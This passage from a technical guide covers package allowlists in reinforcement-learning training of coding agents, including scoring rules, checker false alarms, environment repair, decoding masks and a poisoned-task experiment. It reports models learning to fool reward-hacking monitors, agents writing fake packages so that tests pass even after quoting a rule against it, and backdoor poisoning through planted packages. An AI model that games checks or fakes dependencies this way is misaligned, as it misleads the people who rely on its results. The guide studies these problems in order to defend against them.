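| Drop the attempt | Dropped | 0 | Dropped | +2 | −0.5 |
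| Error and another try | 0 | 0 | +1.29 for two, −0.77 for one | +1.29 | −0.77 |

If solutions that use an unapproved package get zero reward, a working scraper built on `lxml` gets an advantage of −0.38, the same as one that crashes. Training then pushes the model strongly towards the single standard-library solution. That is fine if the developer wants to exclude `lxml`, but the model gets no credit for solving the rest of the problem.

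A reward of −1 teaches the model that broken code is better than correct code that uses an unapproved package. The four broken scrapers get an advantage of +0.38, and the three working ones get −1.13.

Dropping the three attempts that use `lxml` avoids penalizing them. The model still becomes slightly less likely to use `lxml`, because making the standard-library solution more likely makes everything else less likely. Dropping them also wastes three attempts and leaves only five to average.

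### Letting the agent try again

Returning an error seems the best response for agents that work over many turns, because it gives the model more correct programs to learn from. It suits a requirements file especially well, since the checker can reject the submission, report the offending line and let the agent correct it. This is gentler than giving a working program no credit for one bad line.

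*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, explains that a session mixes text from the model with text from its tools. The trainer has to exclude the tools' text, including the error message about an unapproved package, from the loss (the quantity that training minimises). Otherwise, a successful session would train the model to write "`bs5` is not approved" itself.

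Even with the message excluded, if the model switches to `bs4` after the error and passes, the reward also reinforces its first attempt to import `bs5`. The model could learn to try any package first and wait for a refusal. That habit would be dangerous outside training, where an install command may succeed and run an attacker's code.

The developer can exclude the refused line from the loss too, or deduct a little from the reward for each refusal. With a deduction of 0.1 in the honest group, the clean solution gets an advantage of +1.44, the two corrected ones get +1.21 and the five failures get −0.77, which is a sensible ordering. But if seven attempts pass cleanly and the eighth passes after one refusal, the eighth gets −2.65 however small the deduction is. Excluding the refused line avoids this but doesn't directly discourage the preference for `bs5`.

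Limiting the number of refusals also makes sense, because otherwise an agent could keep submitting package names until one is accepted. For single-turn tasks, zero reward is the simplest substitute for a refusal.

### How false alarms train the model

A checker sometimes flags an approved package, for example because its table lacks the entry that maps the import name `dateutil` to the package `python-dateutil`. Suppose all eight attempts at the log-sorting task pass. Normally the model would learn nothing from them because their rewards are equal. But if one attempt uses `dateutil` and the checker wrongly sets its reward to 0, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, which discourages the model from using an approved library.

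If the checker wrongly flags just 2% of correct programs at random, about 15% of groups with eight correct programs will still contain at least one false alarm.

Random scoring mistakes do less damage than consistent ones. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with a loophole that let it bypass the tests, and penalised attempts that a monitor flagged as cheating. One monitor used the model's internal activations, and another was a larger language model that judged the answers. Most runs still ended in cheating because the model learned to produce answers that the monitor tended to misjudge.

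They also simulated monitors by flipping correct labels at random. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than the real monitors, which were at least as accurate before training. Because the simulated monitors' mistakes were random, there was no pattern for the model to learn.

An import checker makes systematic mistakes. If its table lacks `dateutil`, it flags every program that uses `dateutil`, and the model learns to avoid the package. If the checker always misses an unapproved package, the model learns to use it. This is a good reason to have the checker only record violations at first, and to correct its table before the checker affects any reward.

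Wong and colleagues found that stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed cheating better but were more likely to teach evasion. They also found less cheating when they included easier problems, and the same could apply to packages. Suppose the attacker's package always works and the checker misses 10% of its uses. If detected uses get zero reward and other passing programs get a reward of 1, using the package earns 0.10 on average. That is more than programs with approved packages earn if they pass only 5% of the time, but less than they earn if they pass 35% of the time.

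False alarms probably make up a larger share of flags as training reduces real violations, because the checker's error rate stays the same. A developer who still sees regular flags late in a run should read some of them before concluding that the model is still using unapproved packages.

### Repairing the environment instead

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared several of these responses in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. They first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of honest and cheating examples. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 256 small Python repositories with flaws that let programs pass without solving the problem, such as editable tests or exposed answers.

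Their own method leaves the reward of a flagged attempt unchanged. A larger Qwen model then rewrites the environment so that the same trick fails in later training steps. The system accepts a repair only if it keeps the task's specification and existing checks intact, makes the trick fail, and still lets a reference solution and other honest solutions pass.

The last four rows in this table used the same detector, which looked at what the code did when it ran.

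| Response to a flagged attempt | Average rate of cheating during training | Held-out tasks solved honestly at least once in eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Zero reward | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Leave out the attempt | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Remove the whole task | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Repair the environment | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Giving flagged attempts zero reward nearly eliminated cheating, but it penalised more than ten times as many valid solutions as actual cheats, including valid programs that ran too slowly for the detector's time limit. Excluding flagged attempts avoided this harm but left 18.2% of groups with nothing to compare. Repairing flagged attempts also produced 448 false alarms, but the acceptance checks rejected every resulting patch, so the valid programs kept their rewards.

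Removing a whole task after a single flag failed badly, leaving only 5 of the 256 tasks by step 55. An allowlist checker with a 2% false alarm rate would have a similar effect. A task with eight correct attempts per visit would have a 15% chance of being removed on each visit, and about an 80% chance of being removed within ten visits.

The advantage of repair over the other working methods is less certain than the table suggests. Lu and colleagues used 120 held-out tasks. Their 20 training runs covered nearly as many conditions, so most results probably come from a single run. Repair's advantage over leaving out attempts was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). They studied single-turn edits, not long agent sessions, and none of the loopholes they studied involved a malicious package.

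The obvious fix for packages is to remove `bs5` from the image or add a good library the developer forgot. Either change applies to every later attempt, and the checker doesn't need to judge individual programs. This is another reason to prefer controlled images over penalties.

Automatic repair could fail on a poisoned task. If the attacker wrote the reference solution, it probably imports `bs5`. Removing `bs5` would make that solution fail, so the acceptance checks would reject the repair and keep the poisoned environment. The system needs a trusted reference solution, or a person has to review the task.

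Late repair may not undo what the model has learned. In one run, Lu and colleagues started from a model that had learned to cheat under a different penalty. Repair reduced cheating on the training tasks from 88.3% to 0% within two steps, but on held-out tasks with the loopholes still open, the model cheated in 85.7% of attempts. If a model has learned to use `bs5`, removing the package halfway through training could similarly leave it importing `bs5` wherever the package is available.

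### Blocking package names as the model writes them

A developer can also intervene while the model is still writing a solution. A language model writes one token at a time by giving every possible token a score, called a logit, and converting the logits into probabilities. Constrained decoding changes the logits so that the model cannot choose certain tokens.

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restricts which tokens a model can generate, to stop it from inventing package names. The restriction starts only when the model writes `pip install` in a code block. The system then checks each possible next token against a list of package names. If adding the token to the name so far would not match the start of any listed name, the system sets the token's logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete entry.

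With the twelve-package allowlist, a model that has written `pip install b` can only complete the name as `beautifulsoup4`. It can't write `bs5`, because no approved package name starts with `bs`.

Liu and colleagues used all 706,618 names on PyPI as their list. They compiled the names into an automaton, a structure that tracks which characters may come next, and saved it for reuse. Loading the saved automaton took under 0.1 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds to build it, though a list of twelve names would hardly need saving this way.

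The PackMonitor evaluation covered five models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. On the main benchmark, between 3.3% and 8.4% of the models' package recommendations were for packages that don't exist, and PackMonitor reduced this to zero for all five. On a second benchmark, fine-tuning had reduced DeepSeek-Coder's rate from 16.1% to 2.7%, while PackMonitor reduced it to zero. With PackMonitor, responses took 7% to 28% longer, or about 0.06 to 0.58 seconds each.

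The zeros were almost guaranteed, because PackMonitor allows only names in a registry, and a name counts as invented only if it is missing from that same registry. They don't show whether the replacement names were useful. When PackMonitor blocks a name, the model has to write a listed one instead, which could be the wrong package for the job. PackMonitor also left HumanEval scores unchanged, but those short programming problems rarely call for an install command, so it would hardly ever have intervened.

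Liu and colleagues say that users can supply their own list, so a developer could use the reviewed allowlist instead of everything on PyPI.

PackMonitor's narrow scope is harder to work around. It covers only package names after `pip install` in chat responses, not imports, `requirements.txt`, container build files or complete agent sessions. An agent could still write `import bs5`, and extending the method to import lines would require a separate list of import names.

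### What the mask leaves in place

Masking package names during training rollouts has a less obvious drawback. The model trains with certain choices removed, but users may later run it without the mask. No source here tests this with packages, so most of what follows is reasoning from how training works and from experiments with games.

The mask also changes the probabilities of approved names. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), a theoretical paper on constrained decoding, points out that masking one token at a time differs from taking the model's original answers and keeping only the valid ones. Suppose a model starts a name with `request` 60% of the time and writes `beautifulsoup4` the other 40%. After `request`, it usually stops, adding the `s` that makes the approved name `requests` only 10% of the time. If a developer discarded the invalid answers, 13% of the rest would be `requests`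 and 87% would be `beautifulsoup4`. The mask instead forces the `s` every time, so `requests` appears in 60% of answers.

Training therefore uses text that the model would have written at different rates without the mask. One correction is to weight each token by its importance-sampling ratio, which is its probability under the unmasked model divided by its probability when sampled. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) uses such ratios when a teacher model helps choose the tokens in training attempts. In the example, the forced `s` would get a weight of 0.1. But no weight can help with `bs5`, because the model can't write it under the mask, so no attempt can show that it was a mistake.

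The trainer could instead calculate the update from the masked probabilities. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, showed that this gives a mathematically valid update for the masked model. In their example, there are four equally likely actions and the first earns a reward. The ordinary update is +0.75 for the first action's logit and −0.25 for each of the others. With the third action masked, the update is +0.67 for the first action's logit, 0 for the masked action's, and −0.33 for each of the other two.

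*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) notes that, under action masking, training penalizes a bad but permitted choice more than a forbidden one. This could backfire for package names. If scrapers that use `beautifulsoup4` fail because of unrelated bugs, training lowers the score of `beautifulsoup4` but leaves the score of the forbidden `bs5` unchanged. Without the mask, the model might then be more likely to import `bs5` than before.

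Game experiments show that agents trained with a mask can perform worse when it is removed. Huang and Ontañón trained masked agents to gather resources in a simple strategy game, and the agents achieved a return of 40 on every map size. Without the mask, their returns fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall from 45.6 to −0.9 when agents in a more complex game lost the true mask.

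Those agents were trained from scratch, while a language model has already learned many correct package names. Removing its mask would more likely bring back its earlier import choices than cause a collapse. Bringing them back is still a problem if they included `bs5`.

Training without a mask also has a drawback. In the same complex game, agents can descend only at a staircase. Agents trained without a mask tried to descend elsewhere and learned to avoid the action. Their probability of descending at a staircase dropped from about 2.3% to under 0.01% before they had much chance to learn its value. Similarly, if each type of task has its own allowlist, giving zero reward to scrapers that import `PIL` could make the model slightly less willing to use `PIL` for images. A language model probably distinguishes the two kinds of task better than these agents distinguished staircases from other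 places, but a developer should check.

Zabounidis and colleagues worked around the problem by also training the network to predict which actions were valid. Their agent achieved a return of 43.2 when it used its own predictions as the mask. For packages, a simpler compromise might be to mask some attempts and run others unmasked in an offline container. The model would practice using approved names in the masked attempts, and failed imports would count against `bs5` in the unmasked ones.

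### Training invented names away

Spracklen and colleagues argue that filtering package names as the model writes doesn't change how often the model invents them, so the filter has to run on every response. Their adaptive unlearning method changes the model's weights instead.

The method repeatedly samples answers from the current model. Training reinforces real package names, suppresses invented ones, and keeps the remaining tokens close to what the original model would write. An early version ignored those remaining tokens, and the model became much worse at coding.

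The system trains on each batch of answers several times before collecting new ones. When a prompt stops producing invented package names, the model rewords it but keeps the same technical goal. This is supposed to teach the model to avoid inventing them in general, instead of memorising a few bad answers.

Spracklen and colleagues tested it on two DeepSeek-Coder models.

| Model | Invented names before | Invented names after | Average coding score before | Average coding score after |
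|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 21.23% | 2.56% | 66.98% | 68.57% |
| 16B | 27.75% | 6.13% | 77.4% | 73.17% |

Both halves of the method helped. On the smaller model, the rate was 12.06% when the method only reinforced real names and 12.42% when it only suppressed invented ones. On the larger model, suppression accounted for most of the reduction, bringing the rate to 7.11% by itself.

The improvement may not carry over fully to ordinary use. Spracklen and colleagues trained on 20 prompts chosen because they produced many invented package names. The 40 test prompts were rewordings of the same 20 tasks, so the results show that the effect holds when the wording changes, but not that it extends to different tasks. The edit also affected more than package names. On the smaller model, general instruction-following answers shifted about 70% as much as package recommendations did, although ordinary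 code changed very little.

If training uses PyPI to decide which package names are valid, attackers can mislead it by registering malicious packages there, which is known as oracle poisoning. Checking names against an allowlist instead would fix this, but a strict list of twelve packages would also train the model to avoid `lxml` and thousands of other good libraries that users may need. It would be better to reward the use of reviewed packages, penalize names known to be invented or malicious, and neither reward nor penalize the rest.

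Unlearning before reinforcement learning would leave fewer invented package names in the rollouts. Spracklen and colleagues didn't test whether the effect lasts through further training. If using a suppressed name earns reward in a later task, the model could learn it again, so the developer would still need controlled images and a rule for scoring violations.

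## Handling tasks that need an unapproved library

Penalising the model for using an unapproved package makes sense only if it could have solved the task without one. Some tasks can't be properly solved with approved packages alone, so a strict allowlist either wastes them or rewards the model for faking a solution. The seriousness of this problem depends on why the task needs the library.

### What a fixed list does to different tasks

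A library is essential if no honest solution works without it. This can happen when a task involves an unusual file format or a particular device, or when the user asks for a named framework. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) describes two benchmarks built around such libraries. One uses `ndonnx`, which builds models in the ONNX format, and the other uses `numba-cuda`, which runs Python code on Nvidia graphics processors. Both libraries came out in 2024, so models' training data contains little code that uses them. *Learning from Execution* (2026) gives the benchmarks' sizes as 169 and 187 tasks, all of which would be blocked by an allowlist without these two packages.

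If a task needs an unapproved library, every attempt may fail, and the model then learns nothing from it. An agent may instead write a fake version of the missing package. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) describes tests on small repositories that needed a package agents had no legitimate way to obtain. Two systems for setting up repositories, Repo2Run and SetupX, usually wrote a fake package that made the repositories' tests pass. In one set of SetupX experiments, this happened in all 16 runs without a rule against it and in 15 of 24 runs with one. One agent quoted the rule and then described its fake as "providing the missing dependency that the project requires".

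Matter tested finished models. In reinforcement learning, the fake would get a reward of 1 and an honest report of failure would get 0, so training would presumably make faking more common. Blocking an essential library can therefore do more harm than leaving the task out.

Other libraries are only convenient, like `lxml` in the headings task. With a fixed list, the model has to solve the problem another way, which may be useful practice. In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025), every synthetic project must forbid certain libraries so that the core algorithm has to be written from scratch. But some substitutes are worse than the library they replace. For example, a model shouldn't have to write its own encryption just because the list lacks a cryptography library.

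Tasks about dependencies themselves are the hardest to fit under an allowlist. *Terminal Agents* (2026) describes one that requires building the image library OpenCV from source and installing `pymagsac`. Without access to `pymagsac` or its source code, no honest attempt could pass. *Update from Hell* (2026) presents DepBench, a benchmark with tasks that require both upgrading a dependency and repairing the project's code. The upgrade is impossible if the allowlist permits only the old version, and only the repair remains if the new version is preinstalled.

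Even tasks that install nothing may depend on a particular library version. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 problems based on 26 Python libraries. Each prompt names a library version, and the test environment contains that version. One problem asks for a plot made with Seaborn 0.13.0, and its test fails any solution that uses the deprecated parameter `bw`. The best models of early to mid-2025 solved about half the problems without feedback. An allowlist can support such tasks by approving several releases of a package, each with its own hashes, so that the environment can include the release each task needs.

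### Measuring the loss before training

The developer can estimate the loss by running each reference solution in two isolated containers, one with the task's original packages and one with only approved packages. If a solution passes in the original container and fails in the restricted one, the allowlist is blocking it. If it fails in both, the task has some other problem. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) uses a similar comparison to build VersionExec, a benchmark about library versions. It runs solutions with older and newer dependencies and drops any task whose solution passes with both.

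Agent tasks often have suitable reference solutions too. *K2-Horizon* (2026) builds training tasks for a family of open models from GitHub pull requests, which include the original fix.

It's important to run the solutions, not just read their imports. Matter cites a finding by SetupX's developers that 90% of repositories passed a static check for missing imports, but only 38% passed when the imports ran inside the container.

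A task may be solvable without the unapproved library that its reference solution imports. To check, the developer can have an existing model attempt the task several times with the allowlist enforced, then read any program that passes the tests. If the program solves the problem legitimately, the task doesn't require the library. If it contains a fake package, the tests need fixing as well.

The next step is to count the losses by field. DomainCodeBench, the benchmark in *Top General Performance = Top Domain Performance?* (2024), would be a good model because it has 200 tasks in each of 12 application domains and records their imports and calls to outside libraries.

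Here is a made-up example of why the breakdown matters. A developer has 10,000 tasks, and 9,700 reference solutions pass under the list.

| Field | Tasks | Blocked by the list | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and puzzles | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% |
| Data analysis | 2,200 | 20 | 0.9% |
| Web and networking | 1,800 | 25 | 1.4% |
| System administration | 700 | 10 | 1.4% |
| Medical imaging | 300 | 240 | 80% |
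| All fields | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |

The list covers 97% of the tasks but only 20% of those in medical imaging. If the model's pass rate on medical imaging fell by 40 percentage points, its overall score on a test with the same mix of tasks would fall by 1.2 points, which would be easy to miss.

The developer should also count how many tasks each missing package would recover. Suppose 210 of the 240 blocked imaging tasks need only `pydicom`, a library for a common medical image format. Approving it and its dependencies would cut the total loss from 300 tasks to 90. The 60 blocked tasks outside imaging, spread over four fields, might need 50 different packages. The count should include only tasks from trusted sources, since an attacker who planted 200 tasks could otherwise put `bs5` at the top of the review queue.

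### How far a short list goes

Programmers use a small number of libraries most of the time. In *The Dynamics of Innovation in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, Mészáros and Wachs (2024) counted almost 2.5 million imports in Python posts on Stack Overflow. Of the 4,366 libraries imported, about 17 accounted for half the imports, about 105 for 80% and about 306 for 90%. Some of these libraries are in the standard library, so a developer would have fewer packages to review than these counts. But going from 80% to 90% takes about 200 more libraries, and each one adds less than the one before.

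*So Much in So Little* (2022) found that 54.6% of the dependencies in 7,132 Python projects appeared in just one project, and 89.3% appeared in ten or fewer. *Empirical Evaluation of AI-Assisted Software Package Selection* (2025) found a similarly uneven pattern in almost 800,000 Python scripts. According to the same paper, ranking packages by popularity can overlook better choices in specialised fields. An allowlist based on such a ranking could therefore omit `pydicom`.

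An allowlist can cover a smaller share of tasks than of imports, because one missing library can block a task that uses several. BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python tasks that draw on 139 libraries, with an average of 2.8 per task, according to *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026). If each library independently had a 90% chance of being on the list, about 74% of tasks would be fully covered, assuming 2.8 libraries per task. The real share would probably be higher, since common libraries tend to appear together.

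The mix of tasks is a better guide to an allowlist's effect than any general figure. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes training data drawn from programming contests and coding websites, where the standard library is usually enough. In BigCodeBench, 63% of tasks use at least one computation library, according to *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026). An allowlist could therefore hinder almost none of the contest problems but many of the BigCodeBench tasks.

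### Whether a list would narrow the model's choices

Even tasks that the model can solve with approved libraries can teach it to avoid other good ones. In a study of library preferences, Twist and colleagues compared models' usual choices with alternatives that were gaining GitHub stars faster.

| Kind of work | Established library | Faster-growing alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | pandas, 58% of tasks | Polars, never |
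| Visualisation | Matplotlib, 57% of tasks | Plotly, one task |
| Web server | Flask, 88% of responses | FastAPI, 9% of responses |
| Distributed computing | Dask, 52% of responses | Ray, 16% of responses |

The pattern is clear but weaker than it looks. GitHub stars are a crude measure of how good, or even how widely used, a library is. The models also differ in ways the averages don't show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, used FastAPI more often than Flask. Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries on the benchmark tasks, but the reference solutions used only 34.

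Agents working in real projects use a much wider range of libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that five coding agents proposed to GitHub projects. The agents imported 3,988 different external packages. But only 1.3% of the proposed changes added a new dependency, so the agents were probably using libraries that each project's developers had already chosen. A model's own preferences matter more when it starts a new project.

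An allowlist could strengthen those preferences. Suppose Flask is approved, FastAPI isn't, and the prompt leaves the choice open. A model that uses FastAPI 9% of the time would try it at least once in about 53% of groups of eight attempts. If seven attempts pass with Flask and one fails because FastAPI is missing, training pushes the model away from FastAPI, as it did with the wrongly flagged `dateutil`. Approving both removes this penalty. Approving Polars wouldn't help if the model never tries it, so some prompts would have to ask for it by name.

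Nobody appears to have measured a model's library preferences before and after reinforcement learning, with or without an allowlist. The closest experiment, in *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), started with a model that could write database queries in five styles. After GRPO with the usual penalty for diverging from the original model (reverse KL), most of its answers used a single style. A forward KL penalty, which discourages the model from abandoning what it used to write, preserved more variety. This suggests that training could narrow library choices even without an allowlist, so measuring the allowlist's effect would require a comparison run without one.

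Models can also overfit to a uniform environment. K2-Horizon's training sessions always placed the repository at `/workspace`. When a test put it elsewhere, the model kept looking in `/workspace`, and its pass rate fell by 40%. The developers fixed this by varying the location. They found the problem in a training stage before reinforcement learning, but a model that only sees the same twelve packages might similarly act as if no others were available. Varying the approved packages between tasks could help.

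A developer can easily check for this by asking the model to write a hundred web servers before training and another hundred after, then counting the libraries it uses in each set.

### What each remedy costs

The developer has five main ways to deal with a task that the list blocks.

| Remedy | Main cost | Opening for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for particular tasks | A full package review and a record of where the exception applies | A planted task can seem to justify an exception |
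| Reviewed request | Staff time, and attempts lost while the request waits | Planted tasks can fill the queue with requests for one package |
| Separate environment with wider access | More containers and a larger mirror | Any hostile package in the mirror can run and earn reward |
| Harmless stand-in | Writing and testing an imitation of the package | Small, unless it uses the attacker's package name |
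| Exclude the task | Lost practice, perhaps in a whole field | None through that task |

An exception makes a package available only for certain tasks, but the model can carry what it learns from them into other tasks. If a poisoned task gets an exception for `bs5`, the reward can affect every scraper the model writes later, so an exception needs the same review as an entry on the main list. Like a selection from the main list, an exception limits how many containers a compromised release can reach. Each exception should expire at the end of the run unless somebody renews it.

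A request procedure lets an agent report that it needs a package. A person can't answer requests during every attempt, so the request should end the attempt and go to a reviewer. If the reviewer approves the package, it can be added to the images at the next planned update.

Offering a way to report the problem isn't enough. Matter built a simpler setup agent and ran it with Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model had 16 runs per condition on repositories with a dependency that couldn't be obtained.

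| Instructions and tools | Qwen runs that faked the package | Luna runs that faked the package |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against cheating, with the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| The same, plus a rule against replacing missing packages | 2 | 0 |
| Rule in the main prompt, without the reporting tool | 3 | 0 |
| Rule in the main prompt, with a report that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

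Giving agents a way to stop also saves steps. With the rule in the main prompt but no reporting tool, the other 13 Qwen runs continued until they reached the 60-step limit. No agent reported a problem on a control repository that it could set up properly, so the procedure caused no needless requests there.

The same measures were less reliable in the existing systems. In Repo2Run, they worked only after Matter also replaced a prompt that heavily emphasized passing tests. Reinforcement learning rewards passing tests, so it may be harder to make the measures work there.

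The developer also has to decide how to score a request for an unapproved library. If requests are always rewarded, the model could use them to escape difficult tasks. If they are never rewarded, the model scores higher by faking the package. The developer could include some tasks that staff know are impossible with the approved libraries, reward accurate requests only on those tasks, and leave other attempts that end in a request out of the training update. Nobody seems to have tested this for packages, and the developer would still need to detect fakes.

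Reviewers should treat a request as a reason to look at a package, not as evidence that it's safe. The request should include the function the agent needs, so the reviewer can check whether an approved package already provides it.

Tasks about installation may need a separate environment with more packages. The JavaScript tests in *DevBench* (2026) automatically install any missing npm package. This is convenient for a benchmark, but in training it would fetch an attacker's package as soon as the model imported it. A larger private mirror, frozen at a chosen date and with no other network access, is safer, though it can still contain packages that an attacker registered before that date. Isolation protects the developer's machines, but rewards from the environment still change the model, so only trusted tasks should run there.

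A larger Python mirror won't make every setup task possible. *DeployBench* (2026) requires an agent to prepare an environment that can run a research paper's experiment, which may require system libraries and graphics drivers. *ResearchEnvBench* (2026) found that research code setups rarely failed because a main framework was missing. Most failures involved compiled extensions, extra build tools or combinations of frameworks, which someone also has to review and pin.

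In *PIPer*, Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025) avoided installing anything during reinforcement learning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write setup scripts, while GPT-4.1 predicted whether each script would run without an error and how many imports would remain unresolved. The reward was 0 for a predicted error, and otherwise 1 minus 0.01 for each predicted unresolved import. With this training, the model set up 77 of 420 repositories from another benchmark at least once in five tries, up from 32.

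Predicting the reward instead of running the script prevents hostile installation code from running during training, but the model could still learn to install a hostile package. If a project imports `bs5` and the script installs `bs5`, the predicted reward could be high, so the developer would also have to check the package names in the script. Kovrigin and colleagues expect that running the scripts would give the model better feedback.

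A harmless stand-in is a package the developer writes to imitate the real one. For example, a stand-in for a sensor's library could return recorded measurements, so the model can practise without the sensor. A stand-in works only if it behaves like the original wherever the tests use it. Developers should write stand-ins only for packages that somebody has reviewed, because a harmless `bs5` would protect the container, but training would still reward the model for importing `bs5`.

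### Choosing a remedy

The developer can go through these questions in order and stop at the first one that settles the matter.

1. Has somebody trusted written or reviewed the task? If not, leave it out until somebody has.
2. Does a sound, honest solution pass with approved packages? If so, keep the task and don't change the list.
3. Is the task about dependencies? For an upgrade, approve the old and new versions and put both in that task's mirror. Use the separate environment only if the agent really has to search for packages.
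4. Is the real package impossible to run in the containers, for example because it needs special hardware? Use a stand-in if it can imitate everything the tests need. Otherwise exclude the task.
5. Would approving the package recover many trusted tasks, or an important part of a field? If it would, and the package passes review, approve it for that kind of work. Use an exception if only one or two important tasks need it.
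6. If none of these applies, exclude the task and record its field.

A request from an agent during training should go through the same questions.

In the made-up example, reviewing `pydicom` recovers 210 tasks. Suppose that, of the remaining 90, 30 can be solved honestly with approved packages and 20 are upgrades that need only two approved versions. If the last 40 each need a different obscure package, excluding them removes 0.4% of the tasks. That is probably acceptable if they are spread over several fields, but if 25 are in medical imaging, the developer should look at that field again. After training, the developer can still run the model on the excluded tasks, in isolated containers with the missing packages, to see what it has failed to learn.

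## Testing the defence and finding what it misses

No published study appears to have compared models trained on poisoned coding tasks with and without an allowlist. In the closest work, Syros and colleagues planted a backdoor and then used reinforcement learning without restricting packages, while Spracklen and colleagues trained models to stop inventing package names but didn't use poisoned tasks. The missing comparison wouldn't need malware or a large model.

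### Planting a harmless marker

The researchers write a harmless package that passes its work on to Beautiful Soup, and give it a new name, such as `soupmarker`. They confirm that the untrained model doesn't write this name by itself. They also reserve the name on PyPI with an empty package, as Richardson did with `bs4`, so that nobody can exploit a model that learns the name.

They then mix 200 poisoned tasks with 9,800 clean ones, about the same proportion that Guo and colleagues used. Each poisoned task mentions `soupmarker`, has tests that only code using `soupmarker` can pass, and contains a trigger, such as the name of a made-up client. The tasks must mention the package because GRPO can't reward the use of a package that the model never tries.

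| Training tasks | Open access to packages | Allowlist enforced |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 clean | Shows normal behaviour and performance | Shows what the list costs on honest tasks |
| 9,800 clean and 200 poisoned | Shows whether the poison works | Shows whether the list stops it |

The open-access containers have to include `soupmarker`, or the import will fail just as it would under an allowlist. If the poison doesn't work in these containers, a clean result with the allowlist doesn't show that the allowlist blocked it. A short run on the 200 poisoned tasks alone can test whether the poison works with little compute. When Guo and colleagues trained on only their poisoned coding prompts, five models gave harmful answers to between 59.4% and 76.9% of triggered requests, about as many as after training on the full mixture.

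With the allowlist, every attempt at a poisoned task should fail, so the model should learn nothing from it. This still needs an experiment, because it could go wrong in at least two ways. An agent could write its own fake `soupmarker`, as Matter's agents did with missing packages, and earn a reward for importing it. It could also put the name in a file that no test uses.

A second version of the experiment would test whether the allowlist can remove an existing preference. It starts with a model already fine-tuned to prefer `soupmarker`, like the model that Chaudhari and colleagues taught to import `bs5`, and trains it on clean tasks. The preference should persist with open access and fade with the allowlist, at least when it doesn't depend on a trigger. This version also needs a control copy fine-tuned on the same amount of clean data, because fine-tuning can weaken a small model even when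 the data is clean. Syros and colleagues cite a loss of roughly five points on agent tasks for models with 4 to 9 billion parameters.

### What to measure afterwards

The researchers turn the allowlist off and give each trained model 3,000 new coding prompts in three forms:

- **Plain prompts** show whether the model has learned to use `soupmarker` in general.
- **Prompts with the trigger** show whether it has learned a hidden preference.
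- **Prompts with a document that recommends `soupmarker`** show how readily it follows advice. A cleanly trained model may follow it too, so this result helps to separate obedience from a learned preference.

They count imports, entries in requirements files and install commands separately, because the allowlist may affect them differently. Some prompts should involve web pages only as a small part of a larger program, to check that the habit isn't limited to tasks that look like the training data.

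Task performance needs two figures, one for held-out tasks that approved packages can solve and one for tasks that need other libraries. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also judges defences by how useful the resulting code is. Measuring usefulness matters because a model that stopped importing anything would still score perfectly on `soupmarker`.

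False alarms are easiest to count in the clean runs with the allowlist, where no refusal can be due to the poison. The researchers should separate refusals of approved packages, which are mistakes by the checker, from refusals of good packages that aren't on the list, which are a drawback of the policy. For comparison, the pre-install check in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI. All five had names one edit away from another genuine package, such as `tomli` and `toml`. This 0.5% rate is per package name, so the rate per program could be higher.

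The researchers also need to repeat each training run. Three thousand responses can describe one model precisely, but a model trained with a different random seed might behave differently. With three poisoned runs under open access and three under the allowlist, all three open-access models would use `soupmarker` more than any of the others 1 time in 20 by chance, even if the allowlist had no effect. With five runs of each, this would happen 1 time in 252. Five runs for each of the four combinations would produce 20 models and 180,000 responses, slightly fewer than Churilov collected for his study of invented names.

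### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model never names `soupmarker` in $n$ independent responses. If its true rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The bound is 9.5% with 30 responses and about 0.1% with 3,000. Even at 0.1%, a service that answers a million similar requests a day could recommend the package up to 1,000 times a day. When the count isn't zero, a Wilson interval is suitable. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* uses these intervals and gives one of 31% to 83% for an agent that caught an attack in 6 of 10 runs.

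The formula assumes that the responses are independent. If the researchers run 100 prompts 30 times each, they also get 3,000 responses, but a habit that appears only with certain prompts could be absent from all 100. In the worst case, the sample is only as informative as 100 independent responses, and the bound is about 3%. It's better to use 3,000 different prompts once each.

The bound also applies only to the kind of prompts in the sample. Spracklen and colleagues describe an open-ended range of prompts that can lead a model to name a package, so no sample can cover them all.

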